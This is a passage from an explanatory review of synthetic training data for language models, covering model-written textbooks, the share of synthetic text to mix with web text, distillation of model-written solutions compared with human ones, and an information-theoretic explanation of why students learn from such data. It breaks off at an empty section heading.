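Kang and colleagues generated textbooks in two steps. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model first read a web page and outlined a ten-chapter textbook for schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote each chapter from the outline, with exercises and answers at the end, without seeing the page again, so any fact missing from the outline had to come from the model itself. In one sample, a page about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team became an outline for a textbook on the team's spring training, with chapters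 on its playing fields and injured players. Planning may also matter, since *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that organising synthetic textbooks as whole books makes them better data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Kang and colleagues filtered the results only lightly, removing very short or badly formed text. Microsoft checked its data much more thoroughly for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset, most of which start from excerpts of web pages, books or code. A model turned the excerpts into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, then criticised and revised its own drafts. The team ran the generated code against tests. They also generated several answers to each question collected from websites. If the answers all agreed, they dropped the question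 as too easy, and if the answers were completely inconsistent, they dropped it as too hard or unclear.

Even this data depended on natural text. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in the excerpts could badly damage the text made from them, and that questions written by people worked substantially better than synthetic ones.

### What did the phi models show?

Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test in which a model completes Python functions from a description. Few models scored higher at the time, and many that scored lower were much larger. But about 6 billion of its roughly 7 billion training tokens were human-written code that the team had filtered for educational value. In a 350-million-parameter model, this filtering helped more than the synthetic textbooks did. Filtering raised the HumanEval score from 12.19% to 17.68%, and adding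 the textbooks raised it to 20.12%.

Fine-tuning on the exercises produced the biggest jump, raising the larger model's score from 29% to 50.6%. The exercises have the same form as HumanEval's problems, which probably explains part of the gain, although the team removed exercises that were too similar to the test.

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the approach from code to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text. They trained phi-1.5 on this text and phi-1's data, so its only natural text was phi-1's filtered code. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on filtered web text and code, and another on a mixture of web text, code and synthetic text.

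| Test (% correct) | Filtered web and code | phi-1.5 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 74.3 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

The synthetic text gave a large advantage on WinoGrande and HumanEval but none on HellaSwag. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of subjects, since the team generated the text to teach common sense. The model trained on the mixture scored highest on all five tests, but it trained on 300 billion tokens and phi-1.5 on only 150 billion, so the extra training could explain its small lead over phi-1.5.

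By 2024, Abdin and colleagues had enough synthetic data to train two 13-billion-parameter models without any original web pages. They compared these with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both web pages and synthetic data. The first new model, trained only on synthetic text with more than 20 passes over each source, scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on the mathematics test MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. For the second, rewritten web pages made up half of the training data, and the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. Rewrites keep some of the facts on the original pages, so the smaller gap is what one would expect if the purely synthetic text had too few facts.

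To choose the mixture for phi-4, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 1 trillion tokens each. Code and specially acquired sources, such as academic papers and books, always supplied a quarter of the tokens. The table shows how changing the other three quarters affected test scores. Scores are differences from the final mixture, and the average covers eight tests.

| Other three quarters of the data | Average | MMLU | TriviaQA |
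|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | +0.8 | +3.3 | −3.0 |
| Synthetic and web rewrites | +0.4 | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| Synthetic and filtered web pages | 0.0 | −0.6 | +6.9 |
| All three in equal parts | −2.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 |

Phi-4's final pretraining data was 40% synthetic text, 15% web rewrites, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code and 10% acquired sources. The model went through the synthetic text almost 14 times and the web pages just over once. Leaving out the web pages would have raised its average benchmark score slightly, but the team kept them to improve the model's knowledge.

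Phi-4 still had trouble with facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for phi-3 and 39.4% for GPT-4o. The score may understate what phi-4 learned, because its later training included examples meant to reduce invented answers and the test gives no credit for declining to answer. But the researchers also reported that the models trained without web pages invented more facts, and those models' low TriviaQA scores suggest the same weakness.

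DatologyAI, the company behind BeyondWeb, expects this weakness in any text written from scratch. *Eating the Rainbow*, its guide for non-researchers, argues that such text can contain only what the generator already knows and therefore passes on the generator's blind spots. DatologyAI sells rewriting as a service, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the phi results support the argument with respect to facts.

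### Can Wikipedia supply the missing facts?

SYNTH, a dataset from the AI company Pleias, takes its facts from real passages and uses models to write nearly everything else. It contains almost 80 billion tokens, made mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) explains that one model writes about 100 questions for each passage, varying the difficulty, style, language and type of person asking. Another writes an answer with its reasoning, using that passage and a related one. For a fifth of the questions, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt, which keeps a model trained on SYNTH from learning that every question has a confident answer.

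The team trained a 600-million-parameter model only on SYNTH, for about 157 billion tokens. They also trained two models with the same design and compute on natural text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. They then trained these two on about 100 million tokens of conversations and multiple-choice questions, because otherwise the models couldn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice tests. The SYNTH model still beat both by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

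Some of that lead probably comes from practice, because the SYNTH model spent its whole training on questions, answers and related tasks, while the extra stage added only about 0.2% to the compute used to train the other two. Neither natural corpus was a typical web corpus, and the Wikipedia model's 9 billion tokens had to be repeated about 17 times. The SYNTH model also did poorly on tests that need broad knowledge of the web, which the team attributes to the limited range of source articles.

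Niklaus and colleagues got a much worse result when they trained a student model on SYNTH. They also tested Cosmopedia, 25 billion tokens of text written by the model Mixtral 8x7B.

| Benchmark | DCLM | Cosmopedia | SYNTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 42.56 | 37.40 | 32.27 |
| TriviaQA | 13.76 | 2.34 | 6.07 |
| HellaSwag | 9.25 | 6.85 | 4.71 |
| PIQA | 7.42 | 5.76 | 3.56 |
| GSM8K | 10.87 | 10.78 | 10.05 |
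| Average of all 12 | 13.77 | 10.33 | 10.03 |

Both synthetic datasets also scored below FineWeb's more educational pages and beat only its least educational ones. On TriviaQA, models trained on the synthetic datasets had the same weakness in facts as the models trained without web pages in the phi-4 experiments. The weakness was less severe with SYNTH, which takes its facts from Wikipedia, than with Cosmopedia.

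The two studies of SYNTH don't necessarily contradict each other. Niklaus and colleagues trained for only 21 billion tokens and compared SYNTH with DCLM, a far stronger general corpus than Wikipedia alone. They also tested the model by showing it three solved examples and having it complete a fourth in the same style. This format may not suit a model trained to reason in a notation full of special symbols before it answers. SYNTH seems to be an efficient way to train a small question-answering model, but there is no good evidence that it can replace a strong web corpus in general pretraining.

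### What happened in more than 1,000 training runs?

Kang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how much synthetic text to use. They trained over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on 1 to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl with three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbooks. Each kind made up 33%, 67% or 100% of the training text, and Common Crawl made up the rest. They measured loss on held-out text from 14 sources, including patents, court rulings, film subtitles and novels, and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

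| Synthetic text | 100% | 67% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages, either style | No real gain over the web | Better than the web | Better than the web |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than the web | Worse than the web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In the best-known result, a model trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds Common Crawl needed 5 to 10 times less data to reach the same loss as a model trained on Common Crawl alone. The researchers say this applies "at larger data budgets", which may include budgets beyond the ones they tested.

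They measured the effect of more data with 1-billion-parameter models, fitting curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and checking them against runs of 200 billion, where the average error was 0.41%. The checks covered textbooks at every share but rewrites only at 33%, because the team had just 100 billion tokens of each kind of rewrite. The paper's results above 200 billion tokens are extrapolations, which extend to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the largest run.

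The results for larger models are also partly extrapolated. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, all on 50 billion tokens, and extended the curves to 400 billion parameters. On the extended curves, synthetic text becomes less useful as models grow. Rewrites alone fall behind Common Crawl, a 67% share of rewrites becomes slightly worse than 33%, and making one third of the data textbooks helps less. These projections are a weak guide to practice, because nobody would train a 400-billion-parameter model on only 50 billion tokens.

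The researchers also used the scaling law to estimate the lowest loss each mixture could reach, this time with an unlimited model as well as unlimited data. The mixture with one third Wikipedia-style rewrites had the lowest estimate. But textbooks alone also had a lower estimate than Common Crawl, even though they did clearly worse in the actual runs. That casts doubt on the estimates, or at least means that any advantage of textbooks would appear only far beyond the scales that matter today.

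To find the best share more precisely, the team trained about 400 more models of up to 1 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the largest. For textbooks, it was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but usually stayed below the best share for rewrites. The 30% figure is approximate because this search tested shares of 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The nearest evidence is the 33% mixture in the main experiment.

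### How much natural text should stay?

Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixing natural and synthetic text worked better than using synthetic text alone, but some formats needed natural text much more than others. This table compares students trained only on rewritten pages with students trained on text that was half original pages from the more educational part of FineWeb.

| Format | Rewrites only | Half original pages |
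|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original pages barely changed the score for maths problems but raised the score for tutorials by nearly two points. About half of the total gain with tutorials came from the reading test SQuAD, which rose from 33.88 to 45.49. HellaSwag rose only from 6.39 to 7.71, so the detailed scores don't support the researchers' explanation that the gains came mainly from commonsense tests such as HellaSwag.

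Perhaps any second kind of text would have helped, whoever wrote it. Another of their experiments bears on this. They kept the tutorials as half of the training text and changed the other half:

| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| More tutorials | 12.32 |
| Cosmopedia | 12.99 |
| FineWeb, least educational pages | 13.61 |
| FineWeb, more educational pages | 14.30 |
| DCLM | 14.32 |

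Mixing in Cosmopedia helped a little, so some of the benefit comes from variety alone. But FineWeb's least educational pages helped more, even though they were the worst corpus to train on by themselves. Natural text evidently contains something useful that a mixture of tutorials and model-written textbooks lacks.

Text written from scratch can still help as part of a mixture. When the researchers turned Cosmopedia into tutorials and mixed them half and half with the more educational pages, the student scored 13.88, well above the 11.82 for those pages alone and slightly above DCLM.

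They then varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, using rewrites by SmolLM2, the better generator, and averaged the results over all four formats.

| Synthetic share | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1 |
| 20% | 15.2 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 40% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 60% | 16.8 |
| 70% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 16.7 |

The scores peaked at 60% and 80% but barely changed between 60% and 90%, so the exact position of the peak means little. The first 10% raised the score from 11.82 to 15.1, about two thirds of the total gain. A small amount may be enough to teach a student the question-and-answer format that many of the tests use, although the scores alone can't prove that this explains the gain.

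### Why did one study favour 30% and the other 60% to 80%?

The studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts many kinds of human writing, including film subtitles and patents. Tables and maths problems give a model little practice at this, so replacing too much natural text with them would probably raise the loss. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which contain questions much like those in the rewrites. A model could easily improve on the benchmarks while getting worse at predicting subtitles.

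The natural text was different too, but the effect is harder to predict. Unfiltered Common Crawl is much noisier than FineWeb's educational pages, so replacing it should help more. However, it also covers a wider range of writing, which helps when the test covers a wide range too. The educational pages are a fairly weak corpus on these benchmarks, so a student loses little when rewrites replace them. The best synthetic share might be much lower with DCLM as the natural text, since a mix that was half tutorials made from DCLM did no better than DCLM alone.

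Generators and prompts could also matter. Kang and colleagues used an early Mistral model with two rewriting styles, while Niklaus and colleagues ran their sweep with the best generator and the four best formats from their earlier tests. The best share in that sweep depended partly on the format. It was 70% to 80% for maths problems and tables, and about 60% for FAQs and tutorials.

The size of the training runs is a less likely explanation, because the sweep trained 1.2-billion-parameter students on 21 billion tokens, close to the upper end of the search by Kang and colleagues. Neither study tested whether its best share holds for a large model trained on trillions of tokens.

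The two headline figures also make the disagreement look larger than it is. For rewrites, Kang and colleagues found little difference between shares of 33% and 67%, and Niklaus and colleagues found little between 60% and 90%. A developer who mixed rewritten pages and natural text about equally would be near the best result in both studies. For textbooks written from scratch, a share of a third or less is safer.

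### What shares do large models use?

Most leading developers don't publish their training mixtures. *It's All Training* notes that many of them add model-written text to their pretraining data, but none of those datasets is public, so the available figures come from a few unusually open projects.

Synthetic text made up 55% of Phi-4's training data, counting rewritten web pages, and some of its code was also synthetic. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset is 30% synthetic.

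The largest documented case is Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 13 billion of them for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. The model trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. DatologyAI prepared the corpus and generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten English web text, 1 trillion were in other languages, and 0.8 trillion were code. If each of these tokens went into the corpus once, the synthetic share was just over 40%.

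*Eating the Rainbow* gives a higher figure for the same corpus, with more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 10 trillion from the web. But a DatologyAI case study gives "over 8 trillion", which agrees with the technical report, so 40% is the better estimate.

Trinity's synthetic data came mainly from rewriting existing web pages and code files, and the corpus still contained more than 11 trillion other tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues credit the model's results to the data preparation as a whole, so it is unclear how much the synthetic data contributed or whether a different share of it would have worked better.

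## Do model-written answers teach better than human-written ones?

In fine-tuning, researchers can keep the questions the same and change only who wrote the answers. Most such comparisons use maths and programming problems, because a program can check a final answer or run the code. On these problems, models trained on model-written solutions have usually scored higher than models trained on human-written ones. There is much less evidence about general instructions, such as requests to explain an idea or write a letter.

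### How rejection sampling works

Rejection sampling turns a set of problems with known answers into training data. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from a set called APPS. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each maths problem, or 64 to each programming problem, by random sampling.
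2. A program keeps the maths solutions with the right final answer and the code that passes the problem's tests.
3. The researchers keep at most 10 solutions per problem. Otherwise easy problems, which yield many correct solutions, would dominate the data.
4. They fine-tune the original model on what is left, and the new model writes the solutions for the next round.

The fine-tuning step maximises the average of r(x, y) log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to solution y of problem x. The reward r is 1 for a solution that passed the check and 0 for any other, so failed solutions have no effect.

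Very hard problems tend to drop out of the training data. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, there is a 72% chance that 32 attempts will include no correct solution. Repeating the process can recover some of these problems, because the model improves between rounds. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, a second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

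Singh and colleagues found that this data trained better models than human solutions did, but it had up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data had one. For a fairer test, they took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once. They trained one copy of the model on a human solution to each problem and another on one randomly chosen model solution. The model solutions still worked better, and they also worked better for a smaller PaLM 2 model that had not written them. However, the test left out every problem the model had failed to solve, which is where a human solution would help most.

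### GPT-4's answers against human answers

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) ran the comparison with stronger teachers and five sets of problems. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on up to 1,000 problems from each set, with answers written by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ECQA contains commonsense multiple-choice questions with human explanations, and MBPP contains short Python tasks. The table shows the percentage of new problems from the same set that each fine-tuned model got right.

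| Problems | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4 answers | Llama 2, human answers | Llama 2, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 59.7 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| MATH (algebra) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| ECQA | 68.0 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| HumanEval | 32.3 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| MBPP | 27.6 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

Training on GPT-4's answers beat training on human answers in all ten comparisons, though some of the margins are tiny, and training on Claude's did so in nine. Mistral learned very little maths from the human solutions. It already scored 41.3% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Training on human algebra solutions lowered that score to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3%.

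### More correct, or just more familiar?

The human solutions in GSM8K and MATH are correct, so greater accuracy is unlikely to explain why models learned more from GPT-4's solutions. More explanation may not account for it either. GPT-4's algebra solutions averaged 327 tokens, about twice as many as the human ones, but when Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write longer, step-by-step solutions averaging 452 tokens, Mistral's score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

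They proposed that a student learns more from answers that are familiar to it, and measured familiarity by the student's perplexity on an answer before training. Perplexity was lower for model-written answers than for human ones, even when a different model had written them. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of content, they had GPT-4 and Claude each paraphrase their own answers. This gave two versions of each answer that had the same meaning but differed in how predictable they were to the student.

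| Answers used to train Mistral | Perplexity | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K, more predictable | 2.20 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K, less predictable | 5.58 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4, algebra, more predictable | 2.10 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4, algebra, less predictable | 4.66 | 23.1 |
| Claude, GSM8K, more predictable | 2.36 | 58.6 |
| Claude, GSM8K, less predictable | 5.96 | 49.4 |

The more predictable version did better in all 12 comparisons across both students, both teachers and three sets of problems. Paraphrasing may also have made some answers clumsier, so unfamiliarity might not account for the whole difference. On GSM8K, even GPT-4's less predictable answers beat the human ones by 11 points, so familiarity explains only part of GPT-4's lead there.

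Mistral could also improve the human answers without help from a stronger model. Ren and colleagues had it rewrite the GSM8K solutions in its own style and kept the 73.7% of rewrites that still reached the right answer. Training on these raised its score from 43.4% to 51.0%. On ECQA, Mistral wrote its own explanations from scratch, and these did worse than the human explanations. Training on the ones that chose the right option gave 58.6%, compared with 68.0% for the human explanations, because Mistral had often picked the right option without sound reasoning.

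#### Solutions with the wrong answer

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested correctness directly. They had Gemma 2 27B write many solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on human solutions, on model solutions with right answers, or on model solutions with wrong answers. These are the best test scores that each student reached during training, in percent:

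| Student and test | Human | Model, right answers | Model, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 47 | 45 |

Even training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human-written ones. The gap on MATH is small, at two points, or ten problems on a 500-problem test, but the gaps on GSM8K are large.

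A solution's final answer is only a rough indicator of whether its reasoning is sound. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, Gemma had to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. It split the problem into overlapping cases, counted some choices twice and missed others, but still reached the correct total of nine.

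Familiar text helps a student model only if enough of the reasoning in it is sound, though. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. The 2-billion-parameter student scored 18% on MATH when 25% of the solutions were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. That last score is less than half what it got from human solutions. The flawed solutions were about as predictable to the student as the right-answer ones, with a starting loss of 0.59 against 0.57, and more predictable than the human solutions, which started at 0.86.

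Training on paraphrased versions of the human MATH solutions raised the 9-billion-parameter student's score from 30% to 37%, the best result of any dataset. The researchers credit familiarity, but paraphrasing barely lowered the perplexity they measured, from 3.996 to 3.873. Some other quality of the paraphrases, such as clearer or more uniform writing, may have helped more.

### Teaching a model to reason at length

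Newer reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, often trying an approach, checking it and starting again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a first version, R1-Zero, learned to do this through reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and correct formatting. The researchers gave R1-Zero no worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit it. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training for the final version, R1, began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and used both reinforcement learning and rejection sampling.

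DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. The distilled models did better than the original instruction-tuned versions. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they also did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several groups that soon built open datasets of checked R1 solutions to reproduce the result. But none of these experiments compared R1's solutions with human solutions to the same problems.

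Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared human-written and model-written solutions on a small scale in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They asked former competitors, including students, professors and engineers, to write down their thinking in great detail for 50 competition-style problems. They also collected solutions to the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on each set and tested both versions on 256 problems from recent competitions, averaging over 64 attempts.

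| Training data | Average length (tokens) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, first version | 2,679 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5 |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 1,367 | 10.0 |
| QwQ solutions, right answers | 3,444 | 19.3 |
| QwQ solutions, wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.2 |

The volunteers revised their solutions three times to make them more like a model's reasoning. They added headings such as "But wait...", worked through special cases first, and put the steps in the order someone might discover them, but none of these changes helped. Removing phrases like "but wait" from QwQ's solutions also made little difference. The student still scored 18.7%, so it was evidently learning from more than stock phrases.

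Du and colleagues suggest two reasons why the human-written solutions failed. Several people wrote them, each in a different style, so 50 examples gave the student model little consistency to learn from. People also tend to write up a solution after they have found it, which leaves out the search. The comparison is extreme because it used very few examples and a teacher from the same model family as the student. It shows that 50 expert solutions are a poor way to start this kind of reasoning in a model, but thousands in a uniform style might do better.

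### Using human solutions as hints

Human solutions can still help with problems a model cannot solve, where rejection sampling finds nothing to keep. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, collected 417 AIME problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 32 attempts. They also collected 669 olympiad proofs written by a coach to train two newer reasoning models. But experts write for other people and skip steps a reader can fill in, so a reasoning model trained on their solutions learns to skip steps it needs.

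So the researchers had each model rewrite the solutions for itself. For the reasoning models, one copy of the model, the student, proposes each token, and a second copy, which is given the expert's solution, replaces any token to which it assigns too low a probability. Training then makes the student more like the copy given the full solution and less like another copy given only the solution's intermediate results, because the latter tends to jump to a known result without deriving it. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this method raised by up to 31% the chance that at least one of 128 attempts would be correct.

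Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, used a simpler version of the idea on 4,428 olympiad problems. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model the first 80% of a human solution as a hint and asked it to solve the problem itself. In 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 5.85% of the problems only with the hint and 3.61% only without it. Training the model on the solutions it wrote with hints before reinforcement learning raised its final score on the 2025 AIME slightly, from 60.5% to 61.6%. Training directly on the human solutions did clearly worse.

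Model-written data can have the same style problem. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that training on the student's own reasoning worked better than training on reasoning from R1, a stronger model. *Weasel* (2026), which studied agents that use websites, found that training on expert reasoning in a different style could leave a model worse than before. It solved this by keeping the expert's actions and having the student write the reasoning for them.

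### Do students copy more than style?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an influential early critique, argued that model-written answers mostly don't teach better. It studied open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these gaps, so their ratings overstated the imitation's success.

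Later distillation results have superseded this conclusion for maths and code. The gains now appear in correct answers and passed tests, measures that don't reward style. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on 50 QwQ solutions scored 19.3%, while a specialised maths model with 72 billion parameters scored 11.7%. The teacher's text now includes the working as well as the answer, and the students start with far more mathematical knowledge.

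Other parts of the critique have held up better. Its main advice was to build stronger base models, and consistent with that, the students with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned no such reasoning from the QwQ solutions. The phi models' trouble with facts also suggests that imitation remains a weak way to pass on knowledge. *RLKD* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning misses part of the skill, because the student sees only the path the teacher took and not the other steps it could have chosen along the way. *RLKD* rewards the student for matching the structure of the teacher's reasoning, and reports better results than ordinary distillation.

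### Who should write the questions?

Human input may matter more in the instructions than in the answers. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, paired human-written instructions with model-written answers. Models trained on these pairs performed better than models trained on existing datasets written entirely by models, so they conclude that human-written instructions are still worth having. When they applied the method to a new language, the trained models learned to follow instructions in it but lacked knowledge of its culture.

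Direct evidence about human responses to general instructions is weak. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a version of the model fine-tuned only on human-produced data scored lower on some benchmarks than a version trained on other data, but the two versions differed in their instructions as well as their responses. LIMA's small, mostly human-written set beat a much larger machine-generated one, but the questions in those two sets also differed.

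#### Adjusting the difficulty

A model that writes its own questions can also fit them to the student model. In Meta's *Autodata* project, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had an agent read a computer science paper and write a question with a marking scheme. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It and a Qwen model about 100 times larger each answered the question three times. The agent kept the question if the larger model averaged at least 65%, the student averaged below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Otherwise it used the marks as feedback and tried again.

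Ordinary prompting had produced questions that were too easy. The student averaged 67.7% on them and the larger model 69.6%. The agent needed an average of 6.6 rounds to write an acceptable question, and on those questions the student averaged 45.8% and the larger model 77.2%.

Legal questions had the opposite problem. The student averaged only 15.9% and often scored zero on every attempt, which matters because of how it was learning. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that the team used, the student makes a group of attempts at each question, and each attempt with reward r gets the weight

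A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If four of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the good attempts get a weight of +1 and the bad ones −1. If all eight score 0, no attempt is better than any other, so the student learns nothing from the question. For the legal questions, the team therefore had a judging model look for questions on which the student's attempts varied. This raised the student's average to 28.3%.

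The team then trained copies of the student on equal numbers of ordinary and adjusted questions. PRBench-Legal is a separate set of legal questions, and Principia is a benchmark of maths and physics problems. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary questions | Adjusted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Computer science, adjusted questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
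| PRBench-Legal | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Principia | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

On PRBench-Legal, the small student outscored the larger Qwen model, which had no extra training and scored 40.4%. The computer science results are less convincing because the same model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions and marked the answers in both training and testing. GPT-5 marked the legal test independently, but the adjusted legal questions were also shorter, and so closer in form to PRBench's, which may explain part of that gain. On Principia the difference was small. The baseline was always other synthetic data, so the experiments don't show whether the agent's questions are better than those a person would write.

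Difficulty may matter much less when a student copies finished solutions. Du and colleagues found that training on QwQ's solutions to easy, medium or hard problems worked about equally well, with scores between 19.4% and 21.2%. A student can imitate a solution to a problem it could never solve, but in reinforcement learning it has to succeed sometimes to learn. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write training tasks for other agents, explicitly requires each task to be hard enough to be useful but easy enough that the student sometimes succeeds.

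## How can a student gain from text that a model wrote?

A model that rewrites a web page makes no new observations. Everything in its output comes from its training, its prompt or chance, so it is puzzling that a student can learn more from that output than from the original page.

Information theory makes the puzzle exact. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let W be the facts about the world, T everything that the teacher and its inputs hold, and Y the text the teacher writes. The data processing inequality states that

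I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; T).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that T and Y together hold about W can be split in two ways:

I(W; T) + I(W; Y | T) = I(W; Y) + I(W; T | Y).

The teacher writes Y from T alone, so Y adds no information about W once T is known, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(W; Y) cannot exceed I(W; T). For example, a teacher that has never seen a ferry's timetable can write "six crossings a day", but it would write the same thing if the ferry made eight.

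The inequality does not prevent a student from gaining. It compares the text with the information in the teacher and its inputs, and the student usually has much less of this information. It also counts everything the text implies, as if the reader had unlimited time to work it out. A student can therefore gain from the teacher's knowledge, a source document's content, a verifier's judgement, the removal of errors, or computation the teacher has already done.

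### The teacher's knowledge

A large teacher has usually read far more than its student, and its text passes some of that on. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, try to measure how much the teacher adds. They define the information gain as

ΔI = H(output) − I(prompt's contribution; output),

where H is entropy, the total information in the output. Subtracting the part that came from the prompt leaves the part that came from the teacher. In the classic picture of learning, a network squeezes information out of its input as through a bottleneck. Here the teacher puts information in, so Gan and Liu call the process a reverse bottleneck.

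Their main result is an upper limit on the gap between a student's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic training data:

gap ≤ C(d₁ + d₂) + k √((R − ΔI) / n).

Here, d₁ is the distance between the real task's data and the teacher's usual output, and d₂ is the distance between that output and the finished dataset. In the other terms, n is the number of examples, C and k are constants for a given loss and network, and R collects several further terms, including how much the student's weights depend on the prompts and the teacher. The limit falls when the teacher's usual output is closer to the task's data, when there are more examples, and when the teacher adds more information.

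Lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower error, though. Random nonsense also has high entropy and would raise ΔI, so the formula needs the distance terms to penalise it. Gan and Liu lacked the computing power to test the theory on language models, so they used simulated clusters of points. The real data covered only some of the true clusters, while the teacher covered all of them and some false ones. Synthetic data helped more when the real data missed more of the true clusters, and less when the teacher had more false ones.

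### The source document

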